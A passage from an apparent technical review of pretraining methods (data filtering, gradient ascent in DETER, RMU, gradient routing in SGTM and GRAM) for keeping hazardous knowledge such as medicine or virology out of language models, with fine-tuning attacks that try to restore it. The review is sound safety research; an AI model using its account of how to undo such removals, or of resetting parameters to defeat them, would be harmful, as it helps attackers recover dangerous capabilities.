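This result seems to contradict Rathi and Radford's because the tasks are different. Knowing little about a subject can help a model refuse all requests about it, but when the model should refuse only some of them, knowledge helps it tell which ones. The method of Lee and colleagues is also meant only for models that stay on the developer's servers, because it deliberately keeps the hazardous knowledge in the parameters, where anyone with the weights could try to extract it.

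### How good do the labels have to be?

Both kinds of token filtering depend on the classifier. Rathi and Radford measured this dependence by randomly flipping some of its labels, from medical to non-medical and the reverse, and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is a and the share of flipped labels is r, the new error rate is

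1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.05, the error rate rises from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were already poor. Random flips are artificial, though. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of sentence repeatedly, so it could remove other topics but leave one almost untouched. Gradient routing is supposed to tolerate bad labels better than filtering does.

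A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it marks more text. This removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. The researchers found that these aggressive filters balanced high medical loss and low general loss better as the models grew, because larger models can learn the retained subjects from what is left. But the filters also made the models worse at everything, so a developer needs extra compute to make up for weak labels.

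Training labels don't have to be very detailed. Token classifiers were only slightly worse filters when the researchers gave every token the label of its sentence or whole document. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels also outperformed the weak one, which did not happen with document classifiers.

Starting loss masking 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than using it from the beginning. Filtering only the final, high-quality phase of training would therefore probably leave much of the earlier knowledge in the model.

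Filtering became more effective as the models got larger in every series Rathi and Radford trained, but they warn the trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool.

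## Experiments that train against the unwanted data

Document filtering and token removal withhold unwanted text, but they don't affect what a model learns from the text they miss. A developer who has collected the unwanted text can also train the model to predict it worse. Korbak and colleagues tried a mild version of this in 2023, and Glarou and Jaggi tried full gradient ascent in November 2026.

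### An early comparison on undesirable text

The 2023 models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Each of the three tasks had an automatic scorer: a classifier for insults and threats, a detector of personal data such as email addresses, and a program that checks Python code against a style guide. Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each finished model. They measured general ability mainly by how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

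Filtering gave the cleanest or second-cleanest output on every task, but on the personal data and code style tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method did. Weighting each sentence by its score made the output only slightly cleaner and still did a lot of damage to general ability.

Unlikelihood training, the fading form of gradient ascent described earlier, greatly reduced insults but barely reduced personal data or style errors. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that provoke bad output, the unlikelihood model was the most robust of all on insults and the least robust on personal data. This may be because insults use distinctive words, which training can make less likely without affecting much else, whereas names and addresses consist of ordinary tokens. But even on insults, the method made the model very bad at predicting the last word of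 a passage.

Conditional training had the best overall results. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, trains the model on everything, and then prompts the finished model only for "good" text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar effect when the markers are web addresses and the user asks for text from Wikipedia.

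Like the hazard markers of Lee and colleagues, this method leaves the unwanted knowledge in the parameters, so it would not suit a published model. Korbak and colleagues wanted the model to learn from the bad text without producing certain kinds of text, and they judged it by what it wrote. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether reversal can keep a subject out of a model, or how easily someone could teach it that subject later.

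### How DETER combines deletion with reversal

Glarou and Jaggi tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models, as Rathi and Radford did. Their method, DETER, ranks every document by how medical it is and deletes the highest-ranked ones until 20% of all tokens are gone. It then performs gradient ascent on the most medical of the deleted documents, which make up 5% of all tokens.

The two thresholds differ because a harmless document does more damage in the ascent set, where training pushes the model away from it, than in the deleted set, where the model just has one less example to learn from. In tests, the 20% cut used for deletion caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it deleted were medical. At the 5% cut used for ascent, 94% of the documents were medical, but the set contained only about half of all medical documents.

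After every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered text, the training program takes one reversed step on the medical set. Leaving out the optimizer's memory, the reversed step is

θ_new = θ_old + c η ∇L_F(θ_old)

where L_F is the loss on medical text, η is the current learning rate and c is the strength of the suppression. The strength was 5 in the main experiments and 3 for the largest model, which had 1,030 million parameters. That model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which works out at roughly 1,260 reversed steps among 63,000 ordinary ones.

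The 50 ordinary steps after each reversed step repair most of the damage it does to general ability, so the method needs no separate penalty to protect that ability. The reversed steps add about 2% to the training compute. They also increase memory use by a third to a half, because the training program keeps two sets of optimizer state.

### Why shared optimizer records damage biology

Suppose the optimizer's running average of past gradients keeps 95% of its old value at each step. If a reversed step goes into the same average as the ordinary steps, half of its influence remains 13 steps later, and 8% remains just before the next reversed step. The ordinary steps therefore keep pushing the model away from medical text, even when the gradient from the current text does not. Each reversed step also moves the model partly along the average of earlier ordinary gradients, at several times the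 usual learning rate.

Biology is especially vulnerable to this damage because it shares many words and internal features with medicine, and the broad filter has probably deleted some of the biology text that could have repaired it. Damage to general prediction matters less because the ordinary training steps provide plenty of general text.

Glarou and Jaggi compared shared records with separate ones at nearly the same loss on general text. The losses in this table are increases over a model trained on everything. The last column compares the attacker's fine-tuning with the fine-tuning a filtered model requires.

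| Model and optimizer | Records | Biology loss | Medical loss | Fine-tuning needed, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, Muon | Separate | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 |
| 113 million, Muon | Shared | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 |
| 224 million, AdamW | Separate | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 |
| 224 million, AdamW | Shared | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 |

(Muon is a newer optimizer than AdamW, and the main experiments use it for most of the network.)

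The models with shared records had much higher medical loss, but they were no harder to teach medicine, and the larger one was easier. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. A developer who chose between these models by medical loss would have picked the one with badly damaged biology performance and no extra protection.

### Twenty times as much fine-tuning as filtering

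As in Rathi and Radford's attack, the attacker fine-tunes each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until the model matches the ordinary model's loss on unseen papers. These are the results for the 1,030-million-parameter models. The last two columns show the loss on correct answers to exam questions before the attack, relative to the ordinary model's.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens | Relative to filtering | General questions | Biology questions |
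|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 | +0.03 | +0.44 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | +0.16 | +1.13 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| Filtering with ascent | 2.09 million | 20.4 | +0.16 | +0.59 |

Compared with filtering alone, ascent made the model somewhat worse at general questions and biology, but it harmed biology less than token removal or RMU did. The trade-off was worse in the smallest model (113 million parameters), where the attacker needed only 3.05 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering, and the loss on biology questions was +1.01, compared with +0.49 for filtering.

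The ascent seems to need to happen during pretraining. At 521 million parameters, it raised the attacker's requirement by a factor of 13.5, whereas ascent on the same documents after pretraining raised it by a factor of only 1.06.

The ratio grew with every increase in model size, largely because filtering lost most of its relative protection as models got larger, while ascent lost much less. Under both methods, the largest model took fewer tokens to teach, relative to its pretraining, than the smallest. With ascent, the attacker needed about 0.017% as many tokens as pretraining had used for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. With filtering alone, the share fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%.

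### Why RMU does better here than in other studies

RMU slightly outperformed document filtering in this experiment, but it did worse than filtering in Rathi and Radford's. It also did worse in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, where an attacker needed 13 million tokens to undo RMU and 85 million to undo the weaker of two filters.

Those studies applied RMU to a model that had learned the forbidden subject, so undoing the scrambling brought the knowledge back. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to an already filtered model, so an attacker who undoes the scrambling still has to teach the model medicine.

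The numbers fit this explanation. At all four model sizes, adding RMU to filtering raised the number of tokens the attack needed by only 40,000 to 50,000. One step of the attack uses 40,960 tokens, so removing the scrambling took about one extra step. The ratio of 1.5 therefore comes mostly from the filter.

### Start time, strength and objective

The models became harder to teach when reversal started 60% of the way through pretraining instead of at the beginning. The ratio to filtering rose from 3.05 to 3.67 in the smallest model, from 4.07 to 6.78 at 224 million parameters, and from 13.5 to 16.0 at 521 million. Glarou and Jaggi kept the number of reversed steps the same and adjusted their strength to keep general loss about equal.

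But at 521 million parameters, the late start raised the loss on biology questions from +0.70 to +1.02. Starting at the beginning of training kept about 85% of the protection and did less damage, so it may be the better choice for larger models. The researchers suggest that larger networks may develop medicine-specific parameters earlier in training.

Runs with a late start also took reversed steps more often, one after every 20 ordinary steps instead of every 50. To check whether frequency explained the result, the researchers trained the smallest model with the shorter interval from the beginning, and the ratio was only 2.77. But this run also used weaker reversed steps, with a strength of 2.2 instead of 3.8, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of strength.

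The benefit of a late start is surprising because Rathi and Radford found loss masking much less effective when it started late. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, likewise found that training for safe behaviour generally survives later fine-tuning better when it starts earlier. But DETER's filter runs from the first step, so starting ascent late, unlike starting masking late, doesn't give the model a period of ordinary medical training.

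Increasing the strength of the steps at first made the model harder to teach and did little general damage, but past a certain point it mostly worsened general prediction. Glarou and Jaggi also tried restricting ascent to the medical words within each document. This did somewhat less damage to biology, but in the smallest model it lowered the ratio from 3.05 to between 2.4 and 2.9, depending on how they selected the words.

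They also compared plain gradient ascent with six other objectives in the smallest model. Several of these aim at something like ignorance:

- Truncated ascent stops pushing on a token once its probability falls below that of an even guess.
- Maximum entropy trains the model towards even guessing over the whole vocabulary.
- Distillation trains the model to copy a weaker predictor of medical text, such as its own early checkpoint or a small model trained on filtered data.

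Plain gradient ascent gave more protection for the same general loss than any of the other objectives. In one distillation test, copying the checkpoint from 5% of the way through pretraining multiplied the attacker's requirement by 1.42, while copying the untrained network multiplied it by only 1.04. Plain ascent was the only objective without a built-in stopping point at ignorance, which suggests that its extra protection comes from something other than closer imitation of a model that knows no medicine.

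Ascent made medicine harder to teach to the smallest model even when ordinary training included all the medical text, but adding the filter gave much more protection for the same general loss. Without the filter, the ordinary steps teach medicine while the reversed steps counteract this. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to fit both objectives and so keep medical knowledge despite the suppression.

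### How much weight the twentyfold figure can bear

The ratio of 20.4 is less precise than it looks, because filtering's 0.10 million tokens amount to only about two and a half steps of fine-tuning, compared with 51 after ascent. The ratio would be about 25 if filtering needed two steps and 17 if it needed three. The researchers averaged over three fine-tuning runs but pretrained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies between pretraining runs. Such variation is unlikely to account for a twentyfold difference, but it could affect the smaller differences, such as those between start times.

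Every model needed only a small amount of training data to match the ordinary model's loss. O'Brien and colleagues used papers averaging about 6,200 tokens in their attack. At that length, 2.09 million tokens is around 340 papers, and 0.10 million is 16. An attacker who can find 16 medical papers can probably find 340, but needing twenty times as many papers could be an obstacle in a dangerous subject with little public literature.

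These budgets also seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Most of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. The ordinary model in the DETER experiment had trained on educational web pages, so a few steps on journal papers may be enough to match it at predicting the style and common phrases of such papers, which doesn't require learning much medicine.

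Results on exam questions support this reading. Before the attack, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 higher than the ordinary model's. When it matched the ordinary model on PubMed papers, that gap had grown slightly, to 1.54. The gap for the model with ascent shrank from 5.33 to 2.32 but was still larger. Matching the loss on papers is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has restored medical ability, and the token counts understate how many tokens that would take for every method.

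Ascent's advantage over token removal also looks less lasting on the medical questions. For the two largest models, the researchers continued the attack to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, or about 16 million tokens for the largest. The models trained with ascent still did worse on the questions than the filtered ones. They also took longer to learn medicine than the models trained with token removal, but were level with them on the questions by the end of the attack. That gap closed sooner at 1,030 million parameters than at 521 million. Adding ascent to token removal might do better than either alone, though nobody has reported that experiment.

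Glarou and Jaggi also didn't compare ascent with gradient routing, which confines the unwanted gradients to removable parameters. Their results show that ascent can add protection to a filter, but not that it is better than routing.

### Ignorance and resistance to being taught

Two models that are equally ignorant now can still differ in resistance, because one may learn much faster than the other when someone trains them.

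A variation on the earlier toy model shows how. Let the prediction be s × r, where s is a scaling factor inside the network, and let the target again be 1. If r is 0, the model predicts 0 whatever the value of s. With the same loss and step size as before, one ordinary step on r changes the prediction from 0 to

0.5 s²

If s is 1, the first step raises the prediction to 0.5, but if s is 0.1, the prediction rises only to 0.005. Both models start with the same knowledge, but the second learns a hundredth as much from that step.

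In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on models that had never learned the forbidden facts. They fine-tuned models on profiles of 180 invented authors and treated 20 other authors as forbidden. They then applied unlearning methods using some facts about the 20 forbidden authors, and had an attacker teach the models other facts about those authors. They measured the results by extraction strength, which is how much of an answer a model can complete from its opening words.

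After five passes of the attack, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 16.3% without any defence and 16.2% with RMU. Scrambling knowledge apparently gives almost no protection when the model doesn't have that knowledge, which agrees with the single extra step in the DETER experiment.

Their own method tries to make learning harder. They briefly train a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden facts to see which internal gates the learning uses. Then, in the original model, they push the inputs of those gates far below zero, where the gates barely respond to small changes and so pass back little gradient. This lowered the score from 16.3% to 12.4%. But it gave no such protection in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it, so a defence that works in a small model may fail in a larger one.

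Several results suggest that DETER leaves the unwanted knowledge out, as filtering does, and also makes it harder to learn later. A high starting loss alone can't explain this resistance, because RMU and shared optimizer records also produced high losses, but those losses vanished within a few steps. The effect also lasted well beyond the point where the attack counted as successful. With about eight times as much fine-tuning, the largest model trained with ascent was still worse than the filtered model on both PubMed papers and medical questions.

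It is less clear whether the obstacle is specific to medicine. Reversed steps might make a network worse at learning any new subject, which would also slow the attack. One test would be to fine-tune the same models on an unrelated subject, such as law, and compare how fast they learn it. When Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their own method, three defended models reached almost the same loss on economics text as undefended ones. The DETER experiments measure the models' general ability before the attack, but not how easily they learn more.

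An attacker may also find it easier to remove an obstacle to learning than to supply missing knowledge. In the toy model, an attacker who noticed that s was 0.1 could reset it to 1 before training, without knowing the fact. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that attackers can get around a broad class of defences that only slow fine-tuning, though this makes the model larger. Nobody has shown whether a similar trick works against DETER. If it did, the attacker would have a filtered model and still have to teach it medicine.

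The model might also have learned something about medicine from the reversed steps, since it needs to recognise medical text to predict it badly. So far there is no sign that this helps an attacker. When the 521-million-parameter model with ascent had been fine-tuned enough to match the ordinary model on PubMed papers, it still answered medical questions worse than the filtered model did at the same point, even though it had received 13 times as much fine-tuning. But the obstacle could be hiding some medical knowledge as well as making it slower to learn more. Deeb and Roger's attack, which teaches some facts and tests for others, would be a more direct check.

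## Experiments that confine unwanted knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient ascent trains the whole network away from unwanted knowledge. Gradient routing lets the network learn that knowledge but directs it into parameters that the developer later deletes. When all the unwanted data is labeled, the 2024 version of routing performed worse than deleting the data, while the 2025 and 2026 versions come close to matching deletion.

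### Blocking connections in the backward pass

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's hidden state separately with hundreds or thousands of units. Routing methods usually set aside some of these units for the unwanted subject.

The backward pass normally finds how the loss depends on a value inside the network by adding up that value's effects on everything it feeds into. Cloud and colleagues multiply each of these effects by a weight α:

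∂̃L/∂v = Σ_u α_vu (∂̃L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

Here v is a value inside the network, u runs over the values that v feeds into directly, and the tilde marks the modified gradient. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. Each document or token can have its own set of α values. The forward pass stays the same.

In an early demonstration, researchers trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder to redraw digits from the second 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This failure is better evidence that information is missing than a high loss would be, because they had trained the decoder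 to extract whatever those 16 numbers held.

For language models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Expand: add new units to some of the layers.
2. Route: train on all the text, but on selected tokens from the forget set, slow or reverse learning in those layers' original units.
3. Ablate: delete the new units, then repair the damage with a little fine-tuning on retained text.

The main test used a 28-million-parameter model and children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When all of these stories had labels, RMU gave the highest loss on them at first, but fine-tuning on 64 stories undid most of its effect. The filtered model resisted this fine-tuning best. Once the researchers adjusted for general damage to the routed model, it did no better than RMU. Routing beat filtering only when some labels were missing.

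They also routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "COVID", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and 20 steps of retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on web text, so some of the damage was specific to virology. But retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, and the comparison was with the same model before deletion, not with one trained on filtered data.

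### Why SGTM masks parameter gradients

Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It differs from the 2024 version in where it blocks the gradient. An MLP calculates

a = σ(W₁x) and y = W₂a

where x is the incoming hidden state, a is the list of the units' outputs (their activations), σ is a simple non-linear function, and y is the result. The parameters are in W₁ and W₂. During the backward pass, the gradient reaches y first, then a, then x.

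Suppose the developer blocks the gradient at the activations of the retained units, as Cloud and colleagues did. The entries of W₁ that feed those units no longer change. But the gradient for W₂ is

∂L/∂W₂ = (∂L/∂y) aᵀ

which doesn't depend on the gradient at a. Forget text can therefore still change how the retained units' outputs affect the rest of the network, and this part of W₂ stays in the model after the deletion. The block also removes part of the gradient that should continue to earlier layers. The removable parameters there then learn from an incomplete signal.

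SGTM avoids both problems by calculating every gradient as usual, then setting the gradients of all retained parameters to zero just before the update. It does this in every layer, whereas the 2024 version let all text update some layers.

| Method | Text | Active in the forward pass | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | Forget | Everything | Mainly the removable units, plus the layers without a mask |
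| 2024 version | Retain or unlabelled | Everything | Everything |
| SGTM | Forget | Everything | Only the removable parameters |
| SGTM | Retain | Everything except the removable parameters | Everything except the removable parameters |
| SGTM | Unlabelled | Everything | Everything |

Because SGTM switches off the removable parameters on retain text, it doesn't need a repair step after the deletion.

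The location of the mask made a large difference. When Shilov and colleagues tried the 2024 version on Wikipedia, the finished model had roughly the same losses as a filtered model a fifth of the way through its training. They also tried two versions of SGTM that let forget text update some of the shared parameters. These did better than full SGTM on retained subjects but removed too little biology knowledge to beat the filters.

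### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The Wikipedia experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens. The researchers assigned each article its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles about biology formed the forget set. The researchers labelled a random tenth of the other articles as retain text and treated the rest as unlabelled.

In each of the 16 layers, they set aside 64 of the 4,096 MLP units and one of the 32 attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention block. By my calculation, that is about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

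The experiment used two data filters for comparison. The weak filter deleted the biology articles, and the strict filter also deleted articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The models trained on filtered data took as many training steps as the others, so they processed more of the remaining text.

Shilov and colleagues report a compute penalty, which is one minus the compute ratio. They calculated it from a curve fitted to ordinary models of four sizes.

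| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one. The paper also gives SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 6%. The smallest ordinary model used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest, so the 99% figure lies just beyond the measured range and is slightly uncertain.

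Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the best trade-off. At any given loss on general or neighbouring subjects, its loss on biology was higher than either filter's. They found the same pattern when they removed articles about the military and warfare instead of biology.

In the finished models, however, replacing the weak filter with SGTM raised the biology penalty from 95% to 99% and the penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment from 7% to 38%. A developer who wanted a good medical model would probably choose the weak filter unless the remaining biology was very dangerous. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering may look practical in this test, but they worry that a much larger model could learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses.

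### How long the removal lasted

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning all the models' parameters on equal amounts of biology and other text. They measured how long each model took to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The last column compares the attacker's data with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the Wikipedia dataset.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Share of the dataset's biology |
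|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

To undo SGTM or the strict filter, the attacker needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole dataset contained, which is close to teaching the model the subject again. Undoing RMU took far less text, as one would expect if RMU had mostly hidden what the model knew.

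SGTM's tie with the strict filter may exaggerate SGTM's robustness, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse at general text. In the check for general damage described earlier, SGTM lasted about as long as the weak filter and led the strict filter only for about the first 100 steps.

This is roughly what the toy model predicted. The weak filter deletes the same articles that SGTM routes to the removable parameters, so with a complete mask the two methods should produce similar models. The forgetting from SGTM that remained after the early steps of the attack was about equal to the effect of deletion.

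### A complete model that never learned much biology

A developer might offer trusted users the complete model, with the removable parameters still in place. In SGTM's standard form, this model was poor at biology, with an 85% compute penalty, probably because articles labelled as biology could update only 1.7% of its parameters.

Shilov and colleagues set aside 256 MLP units per layer and let biology text update the shared token embeddings and the shared second half of each MLP. These shared updates made the complete model much more useful, but the removal was less thorough. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before deletion and was 88% afterwards, compared with about 95% for filtering.

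### How GRAM adds a module for each subject

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, with the complete model in mind. They leave the ordinary MLP in place as a core and add a smaller MLP, called a module, for each restricted subject. A layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Attention and the embeddings belong to the shared parameters and train together with the core.

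| Text | Active in the forward pass | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Everything active |
| Restricted subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, shared parameters with probability p_as |
| Unlabelled | Everything | Everything |

The probability p_as controls the leak discussed earlier. In an experiment on children's stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. On removed topics, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.89 before fine-tuning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after a small amount of fine-tuning. Deleting a module therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker when p_as was 1.

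The other probability, p_cr, prepares the core to work with or without a module. When p_cr was 0, the modules never trained on general text, and the core's ratio on general text was 0.98 by itself but 0.87 with a module on. When p_cr was 1, the core came to depend on having a module, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all modules off. In the middle of the range, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module.

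### LoRA adapters as a form of deletion

The closest competitor to GRAM in these experiments uses LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a frozen model. If W is one of the model's frozen matrices, an adapter changes its output from Wx to

Wx + BAx

where A and B are two much thinner matrices that contain the only trainable numbers. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, W had 1,600 by 6,400 entries, while A and B met at a width of about 128.

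Roland and colleagues first trained a base model on general text alone, then froze it and trained one adapter for each restricted subject. Removing an adapter removes the term BAx and leaves exactly the base model. This method amounts to deleting the restricted data from the base model's training set, then optionally training adapters on it. If the labels are right, the base model has no hidden knowledge from the restricted documents. GRAM cannot guarantee this, because restricted text sometimes updates its shared parameters.

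In a test with 100-million-parameter models, the architecture of the add-on had little effect on the results of each training method. The researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and replaced the adapters on the filtered base with small MLPs.

### Results on children's stories

The stories covered 48 topics, of which Roland and colleagues restricted four: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained 26-million-parameter models and averaged the results over five configurations, one with no restricted topic and four with one restricted topic each. All figures are compute ratios.

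| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the measurement uncertainty across three training runs. The post-hoc method MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

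LoRA seems to have removed the most, but its base model was also worse at general stories. Dividing the ratio on removed topics by the ratio on general stories gives about 0.82 for LoRA, 0.82 for GRAM and 0.81 for filtering. This crude correction suggests that LoRA's advantage came from weaker general training.

How closely GRAM matches filtering depends partly on tuning. When restricted text never updated the shared parameters, GRAM scored 0.69 on removed topics, compared with 0.78 for filtering, but its general performance was also lower. The chosen leak of 0.3 improved general performance but made the removal less thorough. The similar scores don't show that the two models had learned the same things.

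In one example of what deleting a module does, a story opens with a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a glowing object in the yard and a small alien. With the module deleted, it wrote a continuation that was still coherent but had tiny robots working in the fields instead of aliens.

The shared core seems essential. DEMix, an older design, gives every subject an MLP of equal size and has no larger core that is always active. Its compute ratio was only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics. Roland and colleagues think each small module had to learn basic language from its own limited data.

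### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used 800-million-parameter models, with 16 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers were processed the same way as the restricted ones, so a model could not do better on a restricted subject merely by learning how papers look.

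GRAM, LoRA and filtering had similar compute ratios on general, retained and removed text. Filtering's ratio on general text was 0.99. On virology, GRAM's ratio was about 0.98 with its virology module on, and LoRA's was about 0.95 with the matching adapter. GRAM's complete model was therefore much better at its restricted subjects than SGTM's was at biology. GRAM's modules were also far larger, with 49.2 million parameters each.

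The attacker had about half a million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of what the ordinary model had seen, and could train on them up to 200 times. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted the attack well, but it recovered most of the knowledge that MaxEnt had suppressed. This is good evidence that GRAM does more than hide the knowledge, although the attacker had far fewer tokens than the 92 million used in the SGTM attack.

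A comparison at 200 million parameters, with one training run per method, gives a better idea of how much the models could still do:

| Method | General text | Retained | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Even the LoRA base, which had never trained on the restricted documents, predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 61% of the way through its training, a ratio of 0.61. The weak filter on Wikipedia left a ratio of about 0.05. The restricted subjects were a much smaller share of training here than in the Wikipedia experiment, so the ordinary model had probably learned less specialist knowledge that the other models lacked. A model with a ratio of 0.6 may have learned almost nothing specific to virology, because the ordinary model's success comes mostly from general language and general science.

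### Scaling from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used more training text for larger models and kept text on the restricted subjects at 1% of the general text. For this comparison, every method retained virology and removed the other three subjects.

General performance stayed close to the ordinary model's at every size, while the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering's. The researchers suggest that small models improve on specialist text mainly by learning ordinary language, which they can also learn from general documents. Larger models learn more that is specific to the subject, so they lose more when its documents are removed.

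The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that a large filtered model is less dangerous than a small one.

The removed subjects were also harder to recover in larger models, but this may be partly because the attacker's sample stayed the same size. It was about 22% as large as the ordinary 50-million-parameter model's training data on a subject, but only 0.2% as large for the 5-billion-parameter model.

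At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's ratio on retained virology jumped above the trend, probably because of a change in how the software combined gradients. The smaller GRAM models used a simpler procedure that weakened the modules' learning, and the researchers compensated by training on the restricted text three or four times as often. They fixed the procedure for the largest model but kept the extra text. Each method also had only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, so small differences there are not reliable.

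### Sixteen models from one training run

A filtered model has one fixed set of subjects, so a developer who wants to offer virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another has to train a separate model for each. With GRAM, the developer trains one model and switches modules on or off when it runs. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or capability profiles. The experiments compared five of these with five filtered models, which together took five times as much training compute as the one GRAM model.

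This works because the layer adds up the modules' outputs, and the core has trained both with and without them. With all four modules on, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although in this experiment it had never trained with all four on. When the researchers added LoRA adapters together, the adapters generally interfered with one another, and performance fell in every subject. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM combines subjects better.

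Access can also be partial. As the multiplier on a module's output increased from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on its subject rose smoothly, and performance on general text did not change. In another test on stories, the researchers increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text fixed. General performance stayed at about 0.88. The ratio on removed topics rose somewhat but remained well below the ratio on retained topics.

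Each module adds about 10% to the size of the MLPs, so storing all four adds about 40%, but the model uses only the active ones in a calculation. A developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights. The complete model on a company's own servers would still contain the restricted knowledge, so anyone who stole its weights would get that knowledge too.

Roland and colleagues have not shown how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant without weakening the separation. Fine-tuning would update the model again after routing had separated the unwanted knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

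### Letting all data update the shared parameters

SGTM and GRAM require developers to decide before training which subjects to restrict. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes NULLs, a method meant for removing any one of millions of sources, such as a single Wikipedia article. The method lets all text update the shared parameters.

In the main experiment, each MLP had 500 shared units, called the backbone, and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Every article used the whole backbone and 100 of the sinks. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title chose the sinks, so the same article always used the same ones. All active units took part in both the forward pass and the update.

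Facts found in only one article nevertheless tend to end up in that article's sinks. The backbone and the sinks receive the same gradient from the article, but every other article also changes the backbone and disturbs what it has learned, while only about one article in 80 uses any particular sink. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the backbone to learn from, and other text gradually overwrites whatever the backbone did learn of it. When many articles contain the same fact, they keep reinforcing it in the backbone.

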